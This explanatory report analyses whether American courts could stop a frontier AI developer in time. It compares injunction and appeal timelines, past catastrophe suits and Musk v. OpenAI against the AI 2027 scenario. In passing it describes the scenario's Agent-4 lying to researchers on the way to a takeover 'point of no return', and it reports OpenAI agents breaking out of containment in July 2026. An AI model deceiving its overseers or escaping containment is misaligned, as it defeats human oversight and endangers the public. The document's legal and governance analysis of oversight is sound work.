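On February 28, 2025, unions won a temporary restraining order against the federal personnel office over the mass firing of recently hired workers, and on March 14 they won a preliminary injunction. According to the Congressional Research Service, an appeals court refused a stay three days later. The government applied to the Supreme Court on March 24, and on April 8 the justices suspended the injunction, which had lasted 25 days.

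In California's state courts, an injunction that forbids something remains in force while the defendant appeals. But if it requires the defendant to take a positive step that changes the existing situation, an appeal automatically suspends it. Even during an appeal, a developer would have to obey an order not to begin a training run, but it could delay complying with an order to rebuild its security systems by appealing. An order to halt a run already under way is harder to classify, and the developer would surely argue that it required a positive step. Plaintiffs in California therefore have a good reason to sue before a run starts.

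Appeals courts occasionally issue emergency injunctions of their own. Pleters (2026) criticizes the federal appeals court in St. Louis for doing this in litigation over student loans, arguing that Congress set up appeals courts to correct trial judges' decisions rather than to make the first decision.

An emergency request can finally go to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices usually rule without oral argument. One justice receives the application and nearly always asks the other side to respond. The applicant then replies, and in most important cases the full Court votes. In *Why Supreme Court reporters don’t make early dinner plans*, Dallas examined 26 significant applications from the second half of 2025. The full Court decided nine that came from the Trump administration, taking between three and 36 days after the last brief.

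*Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis, 2026) counted 49 substantive applications to the Supreme Court, excluding death-penalty cases and repeat requests. The Court took a median of 22 days to decide an application, with a range of 1 to 85 days. The eight slowest were all challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency. Davis found in *Is the emergency docket really for emergencies?* that economic disputes averaged 51 days, compared with 14 to 16 for criminal procedure and civil rights. A dispute about an AI company's business would probably count as economic, although the justices might move faster if the danger looked immediate.

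While the Supreme Court deliberates, the lower court's order usually remains in force. In September 2025 the Trump administration asked the Court to let the President fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. SCOTUSblog's *Interim Docket* still listed the request as pending in March 2026, and Cook kept her job in the meantime. A slow Supreme Court would therefore help a plaintiff suing a developer only if the lower courts had already granted an injunction.

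Losing plaintiffs also face a harder test. Alito (2025) noted in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* that several justices have said the U.S. Supreme Court should issue its own injunction only when the legal rights are "indisputably clear". If a case rests entirely on state law, the Court cannot intervene unless someone raises a federal issue, such as free speech.

### Three fast cases

A federal judge in Florida granted a TRO on October 17, 2024, one day after the suit was filed and after hearing both sides. The plaintiff, a campaign for abortion rights, was running a television advertisement in which a woman said that current state law would have denied her the abortion she had in 2022. The state health department had called the advertisement a "sanitary nuisance" and threatened broadcasters with criminal proceedings, and at least one station had stopped showing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern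 District of Florida's *Order Granting Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) barred the state's surgeon general from threatening anyone for showing the advertisement. It was to expire on October 29, the day of the hearing on a preliminary injunction.

Another Florida case, in September 2025, concerned a documentary about a sex tape of the late wrestler Hulk Hogan. Two people sued on behalf of his estate on September 2, three days before a planned screening. On September 4, without hearing from the other side, the judge forbade publication of any part of the tape.

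The order lasted 13 days. After the defendant and the film company responded, the judge learned that the plaintiffs did not yet have authority to act for the estate when they sued. The film used only 38 seconds of the tape, taken from news reports, and the plaintiffs had not mentioned that courts had rejected similar requests before. The *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) explains that the first ruling was based on the plaintiffs' account and made with little time before the screening.

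The Supreme Court acted overnight in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*. On April 18, 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan men detained in northern Texas feared the government was about to deport their clients under an eighteenth-century wartime law. They asked a trial judge to rule within 45 minutes, appealed after 133 minutes, and went to the Supreme Court that evening. The legal journalist Howe reported that the Court ordered the government just before 1 a.m. not to remove the men until further notice. Alito objected in dissent that the majority had acted within eight hours, without hearing from the government or waiting for an appeals court that was about to rule.

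A longer-lasting order took four weeks. The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 24A1007* (2025) shows that the justices granted an injunction for the rest of the appeal on May 16, after both sides had filed further briefs. Davis counts the case as taking 28 days because the statistics measure the time to the final order on each application. The 22-day median therefore doesn't show how quickly the justices can temporarily stop something.

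All three plaintiffs could point to a right that looked clear, at least on the papers before the judge. The Supreme Court had ruled earlier in 2024 that officials may not pressure private companies to silence speech and, less than two weeks before the Texas application, that detainees must get notice before removal. Each order forbade a simple act: threatening broadcasters, showing some clips, or putting people on a plane. Each case also had a known deadline, whether an election, a screening or an expected deportation.

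Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that early predictions of who will win are more reliable when a case needs little fact-finding and raises no new legal question. A hasty ruling in such a case is therefore less likely to be wrong. A suit to halt a training run would probably need a lot of fact-finding and rely on untested law, and outsiders may not know when the run starts.

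A public release, like that of Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027*, is easier to challenge in court. If a company had promised customers it would finish certain safety tests before release, then announced a release date without having done them, a plaintiff could point to a broken promise, a single act for the court to forbid and a deadline.

Bray also thinks the main purpose of an early order should be to stop either side from doing something irreversible before the court can decide, such as demolishing a house that both sides claim. Judges would then worry less about who will probably win and more about which harms they could not undo later. A judge who took this approach might let training continue but forbid the developer to publish the model's weights, since nobody can recall them once they are public. The judge might also require two weeks' notice before any release, which would burden the company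 little and give the plaintiff time to return to court. Bray is proposing a change in the law, though, and for now federal judges have to apply the *Winter* test.

### Court times beside the scenario's intervals

The table compares these times with three intervals from *AI 2027*. It leaves out the period of up to two months when only insiders know about the evidence against Agent-4, because outsiders would not yet know they had a reason to sue.

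| Order or case | Time needed | Leak to committee vote: 30 days at most | Vote to point of no return: two to three months | Release of Agent-3-mini to point of no return: five to six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRO | One or two days in the fastest cases; medians of 4 to 22 days | Fits | Fits, but expires within 28 days | Fits, but expires within 28 days |
| Preliminary injunction after a TRO | 13 to 28 days after the TRO; median 21 | Fits only if the TRO comes within days of the leak | Fits | Fits |
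| Preliminary injunction in an ordinary case | Averages of 2 to 3.6 months from the motion | Too slow | May fit | Fits |
| Supreme Court emergency ruling | 1 to 85 days from the application; median 22 | Usually too slow, since lower courts rule first | Fits at the median | Fits |
| Judgment after a federal trial | Median 30.7 months | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Injunction sought November 2024, denied March 2025; trial April 2026 | Too slow | Injunction ruling borderline; trial too slow | Injunction ruling fits; trial too slow |
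| Steel seizure | Seizure April 8, 1952; injunction in three weeks; final ruling June 2 | Injunction fits | Both fit | Both fit |

A plaintiff could realistically expect only a temporary restraining order between the leak and the vote, and it would expire long before the end of December. The plaintiff would then need a preliminary injunction, which would have to survive a request for a stay.

The figures above give a rough calendar for the race ending. Suppose that the *New York Times* publishes the memo on October 1 and a plaintiff sues a week later. A TRO that took four days, as in Houston in 2025, would come on October 12. A preliminary injunction 21 days later would come on November 2. If OpenBrain then won a stay as quickly as the government did in the case about mass firings, it could use Agent-4 again from November 27, after a 46-day halt and five weeks before the point of no return.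 This assumes that the company obeys and that the plaintiff wins twice, which the last section gives good reason to doubt.

There is also a real risk that the Supreme Court would stay an injunction against a project that the White House supports. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 27 emergency rulings in cases related to the administration between January 2025 and January 2026, 21 of them in its favor. The government chooses which cases to take to the justices, so the figure probably overstates its chances in any one dispute.

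Still, 46 days might be enough, since outside researchers in the slowdown ending catch Agent-4 lying less than a month after the vote. An order to stop using the model would not put such researchers inside the company, but the judge could let the plaintiff's experts examine the model during the pause. Without some such access, OpenBrain could wait for the order to end.

How much time a court would have also depends on the pace of AI progress. At the fastest pace that *AI 2027* considers plausible, the vote would come within six days of the leak, and a plaintiff would need a temporary restraining order (TRO) issued as quickly as the ones in Florida. At the slowest pace, there would be ample time for a preliminary injunction and an emergency appeal, but the median federal trial would still end too late.

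## How have courts treated earlier suits to prevent a feared catastrophe?

Since 1971, people who feared a disaster have asked American and European judges to stop a nuclear test, two space probes, a particle collider, a field trial of altered bacteria and a magazine article. The judges blocked only the field trial and the article. The likelihood of disaster explains little of this pattern, because most of the judges never ruled on it.

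### The Large Hadron Collider

A few critics went to several courts over the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the French–Swiss border where CERN smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light. CERN is a physics laboratory that had 20 European member states in 2008. Before the first beam circulated on September 10 of that year, the critics warned that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm.

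| Court | What the plaintiff wanted | Result and reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | An interim order against starting the collider | Refused by e-mail, no reasons given | August 29, 2008: 12 days before the first beam |
| Administrative court, Cologne | An order making Germany press CERN to cap the collider's energy | Refused: harm too improbable, and the government had assessed the risk | September 8, 2008: two days before |
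| Federal district court, Hawaii | A halt until US agencies had done an environmental review | Dismissed: no jurisdiction | September 26, 2008: 16 days after |
| German Constitutional Court | The same as in Cologne | Refused: no coherent account of the danger | February 18, 2010: 17 months after, but six weeks before collisions at half the design energy |
| Federal appeals court for the western states | Reversal of the Hawaii ruling | Refused: no standing | August 2010: 23 months after |

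The Large Hadron Collider broke down nine days after it started and did not run again for 14 months, The Local reported. Without that accident, the German Constitutional Court would probably have ruled long after the high-energy collisions began.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who brought the Hawaii case without a lawyer, feared two disasters besides a black hole. One was a reaction that would turn the whole planet into an exotic form of matter called a strangelet. The other was a runaway reaction set off by magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The United States had put $531 million into the collider, less than 10 percent of its cost, and had a non-voting seat on CERN's council. In *Sancho v.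 U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that this involvement did not make the collider a major federal action. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in politics.

The appeals court ruled in a few paragraphs, which Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints in full. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They also said the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN, so a ruling against American agencies would not have stopped the collider.

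*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes the European attempts. A Swiss court dismissed a suit against CERN because a treaty gives the laboratory legal immunity in Switzerland. The application to the European Court of Human Rights did not proceed beyond an e-mail.

A German woman living in Zurich sued to make her government use its seat on CERN's council to hold the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. Otherwise, she said, the planet might have less than five years left. Germany's constitutional court, the BVerfG (2010), accepted part of her reasoning. It held that the greater the danger to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and that current science must practically rule out an apocalyptic result before a scientific project goes ahead. This is close to the opposite of the *Winter* test, which requires harm to be likely however large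 it would be.

She lost because she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and barely worked out, and she wanted the state to disprove them. The judges objected that this would let anyone stop any research by writing a warning to fit it. They also held that weighing a scientific dispute is the government's job, and that courts check only whether the government did it responsibly.

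In early 2011 the Cologne court held a three-hour hearing at which a leading critic debated two scientists representing CERN. According to an account by the collider's opponents on OpEdNews, the presiding judge said it should be possible to discuss the risks at a safety conference. This was the closest any of these courts came to considering the physics, and none of them decided whether the collider could make a dangerous black hole.

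### Judging experts who have a stake

Johnson, a law professor, asked what a judge should do if such a case got past these obstacles. Almost every qualified witness would have something to lose. A physicist who testified against CERN might damage their own career, and CERN's critics believed that their lives were at risk.

Johnson argues that the usual legal tools fail in such suits. Judges screen expert testimony partly by asking whether a theory is testable and whether the field accepts it. But the only conclusive test of a doomsday theory would be the catastrophe itself, and the field's acceptance means little when the plaintiff claims the whole field has misjudged the risk.

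Cost-benefit analysis does no better, because changing the guesses behind it can reverse the result. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote the injunction formula, had published an estimate for an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a risk of one in 10 million a year for ten years. His estimate showed a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raised the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million, which produced a net gain of $1.1 billion.

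Johnson would have the judge ask how likely the scientists are to be wrong, and look for the answer in four places:

- **Theory.** A judge can see how new a safety argument is and how often it has changed. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes. By 2001 theorists had shown that this one might. The next argument was that black holes would evaporate, and CERN stopped relying on it after a 2004 paper raised doubts. The 2008 version depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.
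- **Workmanship.** One safety paper on the Long Island collider put the risk of catastrophe below one in 5,000 on certain assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". The authors revised it after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out the problem.
- **Group pressure.** Emails and testimony might reveal that people kept their doubts to themselves or worried about the schedule, as investigators found after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.
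- **Self-interest.** Every author of the two main papers on the black-hole risk had ties to CERN.

He supports this with a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the safety argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

When experts calculate that a risk is very small, the chance that they made a mistake matters more than the figure they calculated. Suppose, for illustration, that they calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

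Johnson's insight is real, but it helps a judge less than he hopes. Emails and conflicts of interest are evidence about whether a safety argument is flawed. The overall risk depends just as much on how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, and such evidence is very little help in estimating that.

The method could also justify stopping almost anything. Most large projects have loyal staff, deadlines and paid experts, and Johnson would let a judge grant an injunction based on any one of the four categories. Johnson recognizes that frivolous objectors could halt any science too complicated for outsiders to follow, which also worried the German court. Johnson also relies on a looser sliding scale than *Winter* allows in federal court. Under *Winter*, a plaintiff must show that harm is likely, and evidence that experts could be mistaken would fall well short of that.

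Johnson ended up undecided about stopping the collider, and thought the odds of disaster very slim. The collider has run safely since then, but that doesn't settle the argument, because a machine with a one-in-5,000 chance of destroying the world would almost certainly have run safely too. The method looks most useful for deciding whom to believe, once a plaintiff has another legal ground for the suit and access to the defendant's documents.

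### A nuclear test in Alaska

In July 1971 eight environmental groups sued to stop the Atomic Energy Commission from exploding a five-megaton warhead under the Alaskan island of Amchitka, in a test called Cannikin. They argued that the commission's environmental impact statement left out scientists' warnings about earthquakes, tidal waves and radioactive leaks. Alaska's attorney general, John Havelock, spoke against the test at a Senate hearing that month, according to the Congressional Record (1971).

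The Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) describes seven rulings in the case over ten weeks. On August 30 the trial judge ruled for the government without a written opinion and cut off discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. On October 5 an appeals court reversed, holding that an impact statement must mention responsible opposing views. The government then claimed that its internal memos were privileged. The trial judge released some of them on November 1, five days before the explosion.

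The memos supported the plaintiffs. Russell Train, who chaired the President's Council on Environmental Quality, had warned that the blast might trigger a great earthquake. He also thought that highly radioactive water could reach the sea within ten years, while the commission's statement put the most probable time at a thousand years or more. Justice William O. Douglas set out these discrepancies in a dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's final order, and accused the commission of presenting expert opinion as unanimous when it was not.

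On November 3 the appeals court agreed that there was a substantial question about the test's legality, but said that too little time remained to resolve it. The Supreme Court heard argument in a special session on Saturday, November 6, and voted four to three not to stop the test. The majority gave no reasons. The bomb went off about five hours later, and the disasters the plaintiffs had feared did not happen.

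A judge could see, without understanding earthquakes, that senior officials had doubts and that the public statement omitted them. This is the kind of evidence Johnson recommends. The evidence came too late, largely because the trial judge had stopped discovery for five weeks. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, this delay may be why the plaintiffs lost. Even so, the Court would have stopped the test if one justice in the majority had voted the other way.

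### Plutonium on space probes

NASA's Galileo probe to Jupiter carried roughly 50 pounds of plutonium fuel for electric power, and its Cassini probe to Saturn carried roughly 70. Opponents feared that an accident at launch, or during a later flight past the Earth, would scatter the plutonium. Their fear was plausible, since the shuttle *Challenger* had exploded in 1986 and another shuttle was to carry Galileo.

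A federal judge in Washington refused to block the launch of the Galileo space probe in October 1989, eight days before liftoff, and a judge in Hawaii refused to block Cassini in October 1997, within days of its launch. The plaintiffs could point to a more familiar kind of accident than the collider's critics could, but NASA had published environmental impact statements for both missions, and neither judge was willing to second-guess its analysis of the risk. Both probes left the Earth safely.

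### Two suits that succeeded

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a University of California experiment to spray potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. It would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms. Three public interest groups and two individuals sued that September. On May 18, 1984, a week before the planned start, a judge blocked the experiment and all further NIH approvals of such releases.

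In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on the university's experiment but lifted the wider ban as too broad. Judge J. Skelly Wright quoted a congressional report that called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk", so nobody was claiming that disaster was likely. The plaintiffs won because NIH had not studied the environmental risks as carefully as NEPA required. NIH had also undermined its own position. In 1976 it had banned releases outright and warned that halting experiments later would not stop a dangerous organism from spreading, but two years later it gave its director power to make exceptions and never produced the clearer standards it had suggested might follow.

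The victory delayed the field test but did not prevent it. In March 1986 a court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for testing altered bacteria, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The university's scientists sprayed a potato field in April 1987, about three years late. In *AI 2027*, less time than that passes between the first strong evidence and the point of no return.

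The other successful plaintiff was the US government, which sued *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, in March 1979 to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from public sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information and lets the government seek injunctions to protect it, and on sworn statements from cabinet members that publication would be dangerous. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26.

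Warren admitted that the article probably was not a do-it-yourself guide and might only help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. But he reasoned that a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while a wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, which courts normally protect from advance bans more strongly than almost anything else. He therefore let the size of the harm make up for its low probability, roughly as in Posner's later formula.

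The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published in November. The predicted annihilation did not follow. The case is a warning about how readily a judge may defer when the government predicts catastrophe. It also shows the limits of an order against one party when others can do the same thing.

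There is one precedent for stopping a private company simply because its work might kill people. In 1946 a federal appeals court sided with a railroad that feared a neighboring coal mine would cause a landslide onto its trains. The judges accepted that a fatal slide was improbable, but wrote that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson emphasizes this sentence. However, the decision predates *Winter* by 62 years, and the experts in the railroad's case were disagreeing about falling rock, a known hazard.

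### What made the difference

Plaintiffs did better by showing that an agency had neglected a specific legal duty than by describing a frightening danger. NIH had neglected such a duty in the bacteria case, and the Cannikin plaintiffs nearly won with the same kind of claim. The claim did not work against NASA, which had done its reviews, or against the collider, which was not a federal project. With a procedural claim, a judge can rule that an agency failed to study a risk without deciding how large the risk is. The remedy is modest, because the agency can finish the study and go ahead. *Winter*, the whale case, has since made even this route harder, because it too was about a missing environmental review.

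Whether the defendants controlled the project also mattered. The Hawaii plaintiffs sued agencies that could not have shut down the collider, and the court had no power over the laboratory that could. In the NIH case, the agency could withhold its approval, and the university was a party.

The national government won in Cannikin, the two space cases and *The Progressive*, where it was asserting a danger rather than denying one. It lost the bacteria case, where a congressional subcommittee had already criticized NIH's reviews of such experiments. The credibility of the harm seems to have mattered least. The Cannikin plaintiffs lost even though official memos supported their fears, and the judge ruled against *The Progressive* because of a danger he described in cautious terms.

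### How AI cases differ

NEPA applies only to federal agencies, so a private company can train a model without preparing an impact statement. A federal permit or a data center on federal land might trigger a NEPA review, but it would probably concern the building and its power supply. State laws that require developers to assess or disclose risks are a closer equivalent. If a state required a particular safety assessment before training, a developer that skipped it would be in much the same position as NIH in 1984.

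Jurisdiction is easier to establish over the leading American AI developers than it was in Wagner and Sancho's suit, because these developers are private companies with offices in American states and no treaty shields them. The nonprofits and attorneys general who sued AI companies in 2026 could name the company that makes the decisions as a defendant, which Wagner and Sancho could not effectively do.

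Plaintiffs suing over AI can also give a better account of the danger than the collider plaintiffs could. CERN maintained that its collider posed no risk, and only a handful of outsiders disagreed, whereas the heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. This matters because the German court distinguished the collider from nuclear power stations. Everyone agrees that a reactor contains lethal radioactivity, so the dispute is about whether the operator can contain it, while the collider dispute was about whether any danger existed. The risk of AI hacking now looks more like the reactor case, since everyone agrees that models can hack, but experts still disagree about whether there is a danger of AI takeover.

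But the German rule has no direct American counterpart. It comes from the state's constitutional duty to protect life, and American courts have generally declined to read such a duty into the US Constitution.

The collider's breakdown in 2008 tore equipment from a concrete floor, but it was an electrical fault and had no bearing on the fear of black holes. The break-out by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes the fear of an AI takeover less speculative, because it was a small-scale instance of part of what takeover scenarios describe. A judge could reasonably treat it as evidence that containment fails, but it is far from evidence that AI systems would seize control or keep it.

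The developers' warnings also change Johnson's problem with biased experts. A CERN physicist had a career interest in calling the collider safe. A company that sells AI has a similar interest in calling its products safe, so its admissions of danger deserve more weight than its reassurances. The company could answer that it issued the warnings to encourage precautions, which it is now taking, or that a halt would only help less careful rivals. A plaintiff would then need internal documents, like those the Cannikin groups obtained five days before the blast, to show whether the people who assessed the risk believed what the company told the public.

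## What did Musk v. OpenAI change?

Elon Musk had advantages that the collider's critics lacked. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it at least $38 million, sat on its board until 2018 and kept the emails. He could also pay for as much litigation as he wanted. Even so, his case took 651 days to go from federal complaint to verdict, and it ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The judge never ordered the company to halt or undo anything. The case may still have influenced OpenAI, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

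### From the first complaint to the verdict

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the suit was for breach of contract, over what Musk called the betrayal of OpenAI's founding aims. He withdrew it a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court eight weeks later.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
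| February 29, 2024 | Musk sues in state court | |
| June 11, 2024 | Musk withdraws the state suit | 103 |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues in federal court | 55 |
| November 29, 2024 | Musk requests a preliminary injunction | 116 |
| February 4, 2025 | Hearing on the injunction | 67 |
| March 4, 2025 | Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denies the injunction and offers an early trial | 28 |
| May 5, 2025 | OpenAI announces that its nonprofit will keep control | 62 |
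| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring | 176 |
| January 15, 2026 | Gonzalez Rogers sends the case to trial | 79 |
| April 27, 2026 | The trial begins | 102 |
| May 18, 2026 | The jury finds for OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers dismisses the claims | 21 |

The federal complaint reached a verdict in about 21 months, some nine months sooner than the median federal trial. Gonzalez Rogers made that possible by putting the claims about OpenAI's nonprofit status first. *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed* (Miller, 2025) reports that she put the antitrust claims on hold. She thought the full case would otherwise probably not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

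Gonzalez Rogers had offered an early trial in the fall of 2025, but the date moved to March 16, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*, then to March 30, and finally to April 27. By then OpenAI had finished restructuring, so Musk went to trial asking the court to undo what he had originally asked it to prevent.

### The injunction Musk did not get

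Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), asked for four orders that would last until the end of the case in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. By then Musk's AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, had joined as plaintiffs. The defendants included Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four orders and explained why in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

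| What Musk wanted to stop | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft discouraging investors from funding rivals | Musk personally had no standing. xAI relied mostly on news articles, and it had raised more than $11 billion anyway |
| OpenAI and Microsoft sharing board members, or benefiting from information shared that way | Both people concerned had left OpenAI's board before Musk added the claim |
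| OpenAI converting to a for-profit or transferring major assets | It was a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust |
| OpenAI doing business with any entity in which a defendant had a significant financial interest | Neither Musk nor Zilis was among the people whom California law allows to bring this claim |

The third request came closest to succeeding. Musk had no signed gift agreement, only emails, including some in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reassured him that the organization would stay a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails highly suggestive but not enough for an injunction, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had once considered making it a for-profit. She did accept that a charity would cause irreparable harm by using tax-subsidized donations to turn itself into a business.

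The fourth request received less attention, but it could have done more to slow AI development. Read literally, it would have covered dealings between the nonprofit and OpenAI's own for-profit arm, in which Microsoft had a stake. The motion also asked the court to stop the for-profit arm from accepting further investment. Such an order could have cut off money for training new models, even without mentioning training. The request failed because Musk and Zilis lacked authority to sue under the statute on self-dealing. That statute lets the state attorney general sue, as well as a charity's current members, directors and officers if the attorney general is a party. A private person can also ask the attorney general for authority to sue, which Musk and Zilis had done without receiving an answer.

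Toberoff and Parkkinen made one argument that would suit a plaintiff worried about AI takeover. They wrote that the public would benefit if OpenAI slowed its pursuit of an "existentially dangerous technology", even if it were not breaking the law. Gonzalez Rogers did not address this argument and discussed the public interest in terms of protecting charitable assets.

### The claims and the remedies at trial

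Musk's amended federal complaint contained 26 claims. According to AI Law Wiki, two reached the jury in April 2026, after he dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had moved its staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company. OpenAI replied that the donations came with no such conditions. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust by investing $13 billion.

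Getting these claims to trial was itself an achievement. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not enforce any conditions because some of his donations had gone through an intermediary. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, reasoning that accepting it would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Donors to AI nonprofits can cite her ruling, but other judges need not follow it because it came from a trial court.

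Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over their gains to OpenAI's nonprofit. The Decoder (2026) put the sum at $134 billion, while Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put it at more than $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit structure. These remedies would have severely disrupted the company, but none would have forbidden it to train a model, so a reorganized OpenAI under new leaders could have continued the same research.

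Gonzalez Rogers also kept the danger of AI out of the trial. Besides restricting Stuart Russell's testimony, she refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". A plaintiff who uses charity law to bring a frontier developer to court may therefore never be able to argue about safety there.

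### A verdict about timing

Judges rather than juries traditionally decide disputes over trusts, and the nine jurors had only an advisory role, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected their verdict. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, they agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late. She adopted their finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict arrived during a hearing about remedies.

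A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which here was three years. Counting back from the federal complaint puts the cutoff at August 2021. Musk said he did not realize that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust until late 2022, when Microsoft was making a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. OpenAI pointed out that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019 and had spent his donations years before he sued. The jury agreed that the claims were too late, so it did not have to decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone had broken it, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him.

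Nobody has ruled that OpenAI kept its promises, so Musk has a point when he says he lost on a "calendar technicality". But whether he met the deadline depended on a question of fact, what he knew and when, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk's own lawyers had also explained in 2024 why such deadlines are useful, warning that every new group of investors would make the conversion harder to undo. They cited the collapse of Sunwest Management, a business with 1,200 investors, which took nearly ten years and $155 million to unwind.

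The deadline is awkward for plaintiffs because they can sue too early as well as too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that its nonprofit still controlled everything and that any harm was speculative. By 2024 the harm was easier to describe, but the jury thought he had waited too long after learning enough to sue. A suit filed within weeks of a leaked safety memo would not have this problem, but one over a developer's founding promises easily could, because companies tend to abandon such promises gradually.

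Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the deadline was a factual issue (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. No Ninth Circuit ruling was public by early December 2026.

In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Swift and Wilts doubted that the claims would get far. Gonzalez Rogers had already remarked that the trial showed a lot of competition in the industry.

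### Did the suit change OpenAI's plans?

In late 2024 OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Musk's lawyer said the same day that the suit would continue.

The timing suggests that the suit may have influenced OpenAI's change of plan. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled 62 days earlier that a conversion might cause irreparable harm, and had offered a trial that fall. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reported a legal analyst's view that this ruling was really a huge win for Musk. On May 1 she also allowed his fraud claims to proceed. If OpenAI had gone ahead with its original plan that summer, it would have risked a court order to reverse the conversion a few months later.

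OpenAI's conduct at the trial also fits this account. Its lawyers repeatedly mentioned that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion, and argued that this made it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. Keeping a rich nonprofit in control gave the company a better answer to the charge that it had stolen a charity, though OpenAI may not have chosen the new structure for that reason.

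Another explanation has more direct support. OpenAI attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing the restructuring and had clear authority over the charity's assets. The suit could still have been a cause, since a company might prefer to credit regulators rather than a rival who is suing it. But testimony or board records naming the suit as a reason would be much better evidence than the dates, and the trial reports by Law360 and Michigan Public and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) mention none. The suit probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, but it is much less likely to have been enough without the attorneys general.

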